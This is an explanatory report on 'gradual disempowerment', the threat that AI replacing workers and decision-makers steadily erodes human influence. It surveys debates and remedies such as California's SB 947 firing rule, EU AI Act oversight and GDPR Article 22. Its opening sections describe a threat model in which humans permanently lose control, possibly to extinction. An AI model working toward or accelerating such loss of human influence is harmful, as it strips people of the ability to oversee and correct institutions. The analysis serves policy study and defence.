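# Policy and Institutional Proposals for Preserving Human Influence as AI Takes Over Work and Decisions

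## How AI could reduce human influence, and what the proposals try to protect

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. It can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its operator asks. Writers on catastrophic AI risk long concentrated on sudden events in which a highly capable system seizes control, but since early 2025 more of them have written about the gradual version. Economists and lawyers have joined them because the proposed remedies are mostly laws and institutions, such as taxes on automation, rules that reserve certain decisions for humans, limits on what an AI system may own, shares in AI companies for everyone, and contracts between employers and unions. Some of these are already in force somewhere, while others exist only in papers.

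The proposals all aim, or claim to aim, to protect human influence, meaning people's ability to change what institutions do. Influence differs from welfare. The subjects of a rich and generous monarch, for example, may be well off but have no influence. Much of the disagreement about disempowerment is over whether losing influence matters if people remain well off.

### Why institutions need people

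*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) gives the idea its name and its fullest statement. The paper starts from the reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. People exercise some control deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest comes about without anyone steering, because institutions cannot run without people. A firm needs workers who turn up and customers who can pay, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a religion or a political movement needs living followers to carry its ideas, so doctrines that ruin their believers tend to die out.

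When AI does the same work better or more cheaply, people are no longer needed to do it. For example, a manager replaces a team with AI because a rival already has, or a ministry has software handle its claims because the backlog is long. This is delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that no person does it. Each instance may be sensible on its own, and those who refuse to delegate lose ground to those who do. Deliberate control then weakens too, since a vote or a purchase counts for less when the voter or buyer has nothing else to bargain with.

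Attempts to stop the loss of human influence in one area run into pressure from the others. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version that Kulveit and his co-authors presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, gives the example of a public that tries to protect its economic power through the state. Companies that profit from replacing people have a strong incentive to spend part of that profit on shaping policy and opinion, and success brings them more profit to spend. The authors think the outcome could be permanent and could even include human extinction, because other uses would compete for the resources needed to keep people alive and well.

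AI could reduce human influence without first causing mass unemployment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that unaided workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If people in those teams substitute the assistant's values and judgments for their own, and the teams still outcompete unaided workers because they are faster, economically important work drifts away from what people want even though employment changes little.

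### From wages to taxes to representation

Public finance is the clearest route by which losing jobs to AI could reduce people's influence over government. If firms delegate more and more work to AI, the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, falls. Many countries tax labor more heavily than capital, so their revenue would shrink relative to the economy unless they changed what they tax.

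*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this step for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises value added, the worth of what the economy produces, by 12 percent and moves income toward lightly taxed capital. When the supply of public services responds to demand, further automation of the public sector raises fiscal pressure in the EU as a whole and in all but two member states, because the damage to the tax base outweighs the savings. The model assumes full employment, so it leaves out the unemployment benefits and lost wage taxes that automation might bring, and probably understates the strain. It does not predict how governments would respond.

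The obvious response is to tax the profits of AI companies or the use of their models, since that is where the money now is. A government that did this successfully would repair its budget, but it would also come to resemble a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens. A ruler who relies on oil revenue instead of wage taxes has less need to keep people educated, healthy and more or less willing to pay, and can refuse demands for representation with few consequences. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the hypothesis that resource-rich states tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their argument that every industry could come to work like oil extraction, with owners of capital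 renting AI workers and producing wealth without human labor.

The rentier comparison also points to a problem with the token tax, a popular proposal to charge for the use of AI models per unit of text or data processed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that legislators should pass the tax soon, while governments still have an incentive to look after their people. But revenue from AI would free governments from depending on their citizens for money. The tax can pay for schools and pensions without giving anyone the power to insist on them.

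It is uncertain how far the comparison with oil states applies to AI. Norway had a parliament, courts and a tax system before it found oil, and it remains a democracy, so strong institutions can survive large revenues that owe little to taxpayers. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages, and its king appoints the national consultative assembly, but many Saudis live comfortably, so people can be well off without much political influence. AI income would differ from oil income in flowing first to private companies, some of them foreign, and a government that relied on it might end up answering to them. Oil monarchs also still depend on soldiers, police and clerks who can disobey, whereas a state that automated enforcement and administration would lose that check. A model supports the link from automation to strained budgets, but the link from changed budgets to unresponsive government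 relies on the analogy with oil states, and the research behind that analogy is disputed.

### Losing power while living well

People could lose influence and still grow richer. Relative disempowerment means that humans control a shrinking share of what happens while their own lives stay the same or improve. Absolute disempowerment means that they also lose necessities such as food, housing and safety. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the first would lead to the second, because once nobody with power needs people to be prosperous, they will stay prosperous only as long as that costs little or someone chooses to provide for them.

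Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper, questioned whether a peaceful decline in human influence would be bad at all. He pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people now regret that the aristocracy lost its influence in the industrial revolution. The example does show that losing relative power can be harmless to the losers, but it is less reassuring about who gains. Aristocrats lost influence to other people, who could then vote, organize and take part in government on their own behalf, and there may be no such group in the scenario Kulveit describes.

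*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilization could fail, defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic means to restore it. People can keep formal authority throughout. On this definition, a city that lets software schedule its buses has given up very little if it could go back to human schedulers next year. It has given up more if it has dismissed everyone who knows how to do the scheduling, even though the council's legal powers are the same.

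### Moving the problem from the market to the state

The usual answer to falling wages is redistribution, in which AI does the work and the government pays everyone an income. This may be right for people's welfare, but it weakens their influence by making them depend on the government instead of an employer. A worker with a bad employer can quit, strike or look for a better one. A person whose whole income is a government payment has no other payer to turn to and nothing to withhold to press for better treatment.

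In a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes a habit of argument as a shell game. When told that automation will weaken people economically, experts reply that the state will redistribute. When told that the state will need its citizens less, they reply that democratic culture will hold it to account. When told that AI will come to produce much of the culture, they look to an economic or political fix. Each reply is reasonable alone, but the same cause weakens all three systems, and relying on one to make up for another puts more strain on it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on corporations through which AI agents could hold assets and bear liability, gives an example of this. One of its replies to the objection that such corporations would hasten disempowerment is that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and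 regulate AI. That may be true, but it makes the whole arrangement depend on the vote.

A critic asked why the state would matter more than it does now, given that it already enforces every contract and property title. The best answer is that citizens now need the state to protect their income, but the state also needs the income they produce. After large-scale automation, citizens would still depend on the state, but it would no longer depend on them. Owning shares in AI companies would not solve this problem, since the value of a share depends on the state enforcing the owner's rights.

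### Objections

The argument seems to assume that institutions serve people now, which many readers doubt. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy after controlling for the preferences of economic elites and organized interests. If that is the starting point, average citizens may have little influence for AI to reduce.

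Kulveit's short version of the argument already allows for the objection that many people have little influence now. It begins "To the extent human civilization is human-aligned" and holds that most of that alignment comes from people's usefulness. A government that mostly ignores poor voters still needs them to drive trucks and nurse the sick, and they would be worse off if it didn't. So the objection doesn't change the prediction that people will lose influence, but it does mean they have less to lose. It is a stronger objection to some of the remedies, because a law that freezes present arrangements will preserve their inequalities and give no say to people who had none before.

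*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the forum LessWrong, accepts that most people could lose influence but denies that everybody would. It argues that some people will still own the AI companies and lead the governments. If their AI systems are truthful and obey them, these few dozen people should see a threat to their power coming and have every reason to prevent it. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solving the technical problem of aligning AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit replied in the comments that people can lose real power while keeping formal power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, for example, though the monarch, who once had a large say in them, now has almost none. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their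 powers through a beheading, a deposition and the threat of more, so the example hardly shows power slipping away unnoticed.

The dispute changes little for most people, who lose influence in both versions, but it matters a good deal for the design of rules. If the likely result is rule by a few, requiring "a human" to make a decision does almost nothing to protect other people's influence when that human is the company's owner.

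Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out strikes, protest movements and political backlash, and they assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it differently. He expects open conflict well before people could quietly become irrelevant. This is a persuasive criticism of the forecast but not an argument against the remedies, because successful resistance usually takes the form of laws and labor agreements.

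### Responses and how to judge them

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses into four groups. The first is measurement, such as tracking how many important decisions AI systems make in firms and governments. The second limits AI influence directly, through required human oversight, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, or taxes on AI revenue. The third strengthens human influence, through faster and more representative democratic procedures or AI delegates that speak for individual people. The fourth and least developed is aligning whole systems, which means learning how to keep an economy or a state serving people when it no longer needs them.

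The authors expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because limits usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more people have to give up, the stronger their incentive to evade the limits. They also write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend will not be enough.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic about procedures. In his simulation, rules that let people contest AI decisions, together with guaranteed attention to high-impact problems, delay the point of no return from 15–20 years away to 25–35 but do not remove it. These figures follow from the equations he chose, so they illustrate a worry rather than predict a date. His argument that people who never make hard decisions lose the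 ability to make them is more useful. He therefore wants some public decisions to require human deliberation even where AI would decide better, and constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that plan ahead. He accepts that both would be wasteful.

Four questions help in judging any such proposal.

1. Which kind of influence does it protect? A worker's bargaining position, a citizen's power to contest a ruling and voters' hold over a government are different things, and some proposals protect only income.
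2. How can people evade it? A firm can keep an employee who approves everything the software recommends, or move the work to a country without the rule.
3. What does it cost, and who pays? The cost may be slower service, higher prices or worse decisions, and it also sets the reward for evasion.
4. Can its adopters survive competition? A firm or country that accepts a restriction has to hold its position against rivals that do not, unless the rivals agree to the same terms.

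The main instruments differ most on the first question.

| Instrument | Who keeps influence | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved by law for humans | Officials, judges and others who must decide in person | Uses of public or professional power |
| Rights to a human decision or human review | The person whom the decision concerns | The outcome of that case |
| Disclosure, registers and impact assessments | Voters, courts, journalists and affected groups | Whether and where organizations delegate |
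| Limits on AI ownership and AI-run companies | Human owners and directors | Assets, contracts and company policy |
| Labor agreements | Workers under the agreement | The pace and terms of replacement |
| Automation and token taxes | Workers, where the tax slows replacement; otherwise mainly the treasury | Hiring and public revenue |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Company policy; without votes, only income |
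| Competition policy | Customers and governments that buy AI services | Choice of provider and terms of use |
| Public, cooperative or democratically governed AI | Citizens, members and users | What the systems do and for whom |

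## Decisions the law reserves for humans

The most direct way to protect human influence is to forbid handing a particular decision to a machine. A reserved decision is one that the law requires a human to make, even if the person affected doesn't ask for a human, complain, or know that software played a part.

A rule that reserves a decision for humans has to name the decision, specify what a person must do and what evidence they must look at, and set a penalty for skipping the step. These details determine whether a firm can comply just by keeping an employee who approves everything the software recommends.

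### Firing and discipline in California

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", has all four parts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. It applies to automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation used to assist or replace human judgment about people. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, these could include productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer-rating systems. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90 percent of American managers had at least one tool for automated management, compared with 79 percent in Europe and 40 percent in Japan.

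The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers only discipline and termination. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for either decision. If the employer "primarily relies" on a system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the output less than that, it owes the worker no review or notice.

The reviewer's evidence can include supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags someone as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the flag, but could still fire the employee on other lawful grounds.

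The statute also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used, which is the law's weakest point. Suppose software recommends firing a warehouse worker for slow scanning. A reviewer who checks the scan log and sees slow scanning has arguably complied, even without finding out whether the scanner was broken. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis describes a June 2026 version of the bill that would have required an "independent investigation".

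An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the worker so in a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must name someone to contact and state that a human corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data the system used. Employers face a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and plaintiffs may seek punitive damages and attorney's fees. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act directly, but lawyers expect workers to try to use the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees pursue Labor Code violations themselves.

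### What "primarily relies" means

SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", and no regulator has yet issued guidance. Suppose a company's software ranks 200 employees and flags the lowest ten, and a manager reads those ten files carefully and fires eight. The manager chose which of the ten to fire, but the software determined who was at risk, because nobody opened the other 190 files. A court might ask how much weight the score carried, or whether the employer would have fired the same people without it, and the two tests can lead to different results.

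Employers gain from a narrow reading because it spares them the review and the notice. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), expects the phrase to be the main point of dispute in early enforcement. It advises employers to keep records showing that each decision was really based on human judgment. The statute counters the incentive to read the phrase narrowly by shifting the burden of proof. Once the other side shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

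The shift helps only when somebody knows about the system, and an employer notifies workers only if it concludes that it relied primarily on software. If it concludes otherwise, honestly or not, workers get no notice and have little reason to suspect anything.

The act also appears to contain a drafting error. The burden shifts after proof that the employer used a system in a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but legislators had removed deactivation (cutting off a gig worker's access to a platform) from the act's main rules. An employer could therefore argue that the burden never shifts in a firing case. A court may well reject this argument, because the same sentence of the act also mentions termination.

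### What California cut

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Its final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), differs from the law he signed a year later in these ways.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions needing a human | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination |
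| Notice before use | 30 days, for most decisions about workers | None |
| List of systems in use | Employer must keep one | None |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and compile other relevant information, "if any" | Corroborate the decision, or the employer cannot use the output |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No limit |
| Worker's own data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
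| Burden of proof | No special rule | Shifts to the employer once someone proves use |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

In his veto message, reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7*, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even harmless tools. He also defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees, and he wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming regulations worked.

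Legislators then trimmed SB 947 itself. They first removed workers' right to sue, then the coverage of contractors and workers' right to a copy of their data, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. An early draft also banned predictive analysis of workers' behavior and restricted the use of individual data to set pay, according to Mondaq. The law is still stricter than SB 7, the bill Newsom vetoed, because it bars employers from using output that the reviewer could not corroborate and shifts the burden of proof.

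The loss of advance notice reduced workers' influence the most. With 30 days' warning and a list of systems, workers or their union could have objected to a system before it affected anyone. SB 947 instead lets each worker question their own dismissal after it has happened.

Enforcement may be limited. The Labor Commissioner's office estimated that SB 7 would cost at least about $603,000 in the first year. The office said it would need more money if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints annually, and California has nearly 17 million wage and salary earners. SB 947 is narrower and should cost less to enforce, but it only allows the Commissioner to act, whereas SB 7 required it.

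### The European Union's general rule

The EU's AI Act instead applies one oversight rule to many kinds of decision. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, credit, education, policing and justice. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, or halt the system with a stop button, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They don't have to use these powers, so a bank could arguably comply even if its overseer accepted every recommendation, provided the overseer had the competence, training and authority to refuse.

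The rule is tighter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and a recital, one of the act's explanatory notes, allows one of them to be the system's operator. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site, the requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm in those fields.

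None of this binds anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Public authorities face stricter terms. The December 2027 date applies to software for termination decisions, so California's rule on firing will apply five months before Europe's.

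Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management. Without a standard for oversight, it is unclear how a company would prove that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people press it at the right time requires something like an experiment.

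### Health care

Health insurers refuse treatments that they consider medically unnecessary, and software lets them process requests in bulk. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. This evidence rule is stronger than SB 947's because the reviewer has to examine the patient's case, not just the software's data. Insurers can still use software to speed up approvals, which limits the cost of complying.

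The main gap in coverage is that many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans. A second California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

Illinois went furthest with therapy. HB 1806, in force since August 2025, prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with clients. A licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling and notes, and must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. The law targets services that companies offer as therapy, so it may not cover a general chatbot that a lonely person talks to every night. It also takes a cheap option away from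 people who cannot afford a therapist.

### Lawyers, arbitrators and judges

Under California's SB 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the law defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". The other main rule requires the responsible attorney to personally verify every citation in a court filing, whether it came from AI or from a junior colleague. Legislators were reacting to cases such as one described in Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026), in which 21 of 23 quotations in a brief were invented. The citation rule is easier to enforce than the ban on delegation, because a judge can look up the cases, while no one outside the law firm can easily tell whether a lawyer thought through the argument.

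The same act bars arbitrators, the private judges whom parties hire to settle disputes, from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) compares this with a Quebec case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which a court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated authority to AI. Annulment is a better sanction than a small fine because it gives the losing party a strong incentive to look for delegation and prove it.

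California was less strict with its own judges. SB 574 only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its standard on generative AI, and it sets no deadline. The EU classes the administration of justice as a high-risk area for AI, so Article 14 will apply there from December 2027, and a non-binding recital adds that a human must make the final decision. French data-protection law is stricter and bars courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing that evaluates that person's personality.

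### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law the next month, made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. Neither text contains a penalty or a way to check compliance.

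Nuclear states have their own reasons to keep the commitment to leave launch decisions to humans, since few leaders want a machine to start a war for them. The pressure to break it would come from fear that a first strike could kill the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that case. The commitment does little to preserve most people's influence, since in the United States the president alone may order a launch.

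Rules on other weapons are looser. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and the department can rewrite it without Congress. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but no treaty is in force. Competition makes restraint especially hard here, because an enemy can disable a drone that needs human approval by jamming its radio link, but an autonomous drone can keep flying without the link.

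### Deciding, confirming and being able to intervene

These laws differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| A human must | Examples | If the person does nothing | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Denials of care (SB 1120), arbitration awards, nuclear launch | No decision | Copy the machine's draft |
| Confirm | Firing (SB 947), biometric matches in the EU | The output has no effect | Approve without checking |
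| Be able to intervene | Most high-risk AI in the EU, US autonomous weapons | The output takes effect | Appoint an overseer with no time to look |

A duty to decide takes the most work, because someone has to go through every case. A duty to confirm takes less, but the reviewer starts from the machine's framing of the question. Its value also depends on whether reviewers are willing to disagree with the machine, which researchers have tested. A power to intervene takes the least work and suits systems that act too fast for people to approve each case. It fails when the overseer is busy, undertrained or afraid of being blamed for stopping something that turns out to have been fine.

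The strength of a rule depends on more than the verb in the statute. California's modest duty to check citations will probably change lawyers' behavior more than the stricter-sounding "shall not delegate the practice of law."

### If AI becomes more accurate than people

Supporters usually defend reserved decisions by pointing to machines' mistakes. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, called AI systems "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments". This is a good argument today, but a poor basis for a permanent rule. If software came to refuse fewer necessary treatments than doctors do, requiring a doctor would mean more wrongful refusals. Even then, there would be reasons to reserve some decisions for people. Whether rudeness to a customer deserves dismissal is a question of values, with no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. And if a thousand employers use the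 same system, a worker it misjudges will face the same mistake at all of them, even if the system is accurate on average.

Accountability is a stronger reason to reserve decisions for humans, but it often doesn't require doing so. A legislature can make an employer liable for every wrongful dismissal, whether a person or software made the decision, and that rule works however good the software gets. Requiring a named person to sign off adds accountability when that person can lose a license or a career. It is unfair when the person had ninety seconds to review the decision and no authority to change it, because the company can then blame an employee for the machine's error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone".

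Legitimacy does not depend on accuracy. "Nobody wants to be fired by a machine," McNerney said in *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on 'robobosses'?*, a report on the California Senate's website. This is a shaky claim about employment, since someone with a spiteful manager might prefer the machine, and opinion could shift as the software improves. The argument for human decision-makers is stronger for public power, because voters can remove an official who abuses it and officials live under the laws they apply.

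People who carry out decisions can also refuse. Officers who must personally make an arrest, or soldiers who must personally fire, can decline an unlawful order, and a government that needs their cooperation has to take that into account. Replacing them with obedient AI removes this check, however accurate the AI is. This seems the best reason to reserve decisions about force for humans, but the check works only if the law spreads those decisions among many people, since a single commander supervising a thousand machines is a weak one.

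The case for maintaining human skills grows stronger as AI improves, because people get less practice. Sahoo made this argument for public decisions in general. It supports only rules under which people make the decisions themselves, since approving a machine's answer teaches little, but it does not require them to decide every case. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, without asking them to give up the autopilot. An insurer could have doctors decide one claim in twenty before they see the software's answer. The cost would be modest, and comparing the two answers would show whether the software was still better than the doctors.

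## Individual rights to a human decision and to human review

A law can give the person affected by a machine's decision the right to demand a human decision, a human review, or an explanation, instead of reserving the decision for humans. The right has no effect until someone uses it. A woman refused a loan has to find out that software was involved, learn that she can object, and persist when the lender ignores her. Most people give up along the way, so the right costs firms little.

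### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The word "solely" in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions excludes decisions in which a person takes a real part. Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018, a token gesture is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The second condition, that a decision have legal or similarly significant effects, excludes trivial decisions, such as which film a streaming service recommends. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting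 without human intervention.

A firm may still automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automation must provide its own safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are subject to stricter conditions.

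Lawyers long disagreed over whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled this in 2023, holding that the article is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. It therefore works much like a rule reserving the decision for a human, unless an exception applies, in which case the person has only a right to ask for human review afterwards.

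### When a score counts as the decision

That ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose its data on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the decisions.

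If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's claim that it decided nothing, nobody would have had to give OQ an explanation. The lender made the decision but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The agency must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions and provide the safeguards that go with it.

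The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, so lenders and agencies face the same uncertainty as Californian employers over "primarily relies". It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a single company whose staff sign off on its own software's scores. The court was worried about a gap between two companies, but its reasoning seems to extend to a manager who follows the score nearly every time. A lender can respond by weighing other evidence, which would help applicants, or by merely recording that it does.

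### What the firm must explain

The second major ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither the formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived longer at her address.

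This kind of explanation is useful to someone who wants to correct an error or improve their chances, but less useful to someone who thinks addresses should not count at all.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a business secret. A company therefore cannot refuse access just by claiming a trade secret, but the customer still has to take the matter to an authority. CK had already done so, and an Austrian court ruled in her favor in October 2019. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, and the dispute over enforcement was still open when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

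### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut the cost of complying with EU digital rules. The current article starts from a prohibition on automated decisions, and the proposed text instead described when firms may make them. It would also have let a firm treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. For example, an online lender could employ people to read applications, so on a strict reading its software isn't necessary. Under the proposal the software could count as necessary, and applicants who wanted a person involved would have to ask.

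The digital rights network EDRi (2026) said the looser test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition as the CJEU had clarified it, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Member states largely agreed. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text from April 2026 that kept the prohibition with limited exemptions. But the text moved the looser reading of "necessary" into a recital, which judges are likely to consult when they interpret the article.

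EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) lists no change to Article 22, so it is unclear whether the April wording survived. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree their own position (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times), and they were still debating it in November. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force as of December 2026.

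### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, limits the GDPR's prohibition on such decisions mostly to those that use sensitive data. For other significant automated decisions, a firm can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

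The act treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, a clearer test than "solely". But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, with Parliament's approval, so a government keen to automate could lower the standard without a new act.

Britain lost little by loosening the rule. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its decision that British law protects personal data adequately, so data can keep flowing from the EU. A country that keeps the stricter rule is also partly protected, because the GDPR applies to foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A British lender can automate more freely at home, but not when it lends to customers in France.

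### Decisions that a person signs

None of these rights helps much when an employee makes the final decision on a machine's advice, unless the employee's part is a formality. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers this case. When an organization bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, an affected person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not a human was involved. But the article gives no right to a new decision.

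People also need to know that a system was used. Article 26(11) requires organizations to tell them. According to Digital Policy Alert, the amendments that postponed the high-risk rules also set new dates for this duty. Article 86 is in a different chapter and may formally have applied since August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so few people are likely to use it successfully before December 2027.

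### Opting out in California

When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he wanted to see how regulations from California's privacy agency worked in practice. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. These rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which software entirely or almost entirely replaces human judgment. Businesses must notify people beforehand and let them opt out, and people can ask how the software reached its result.

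A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. An opt-out lets a person avoid the software altogether, while an appeal begins after the software has decided. If enough people opted out, the business might have to keep staff who can do the work. Most businesses will probably choose the appeal because they would have to handle fewer cases by hand.

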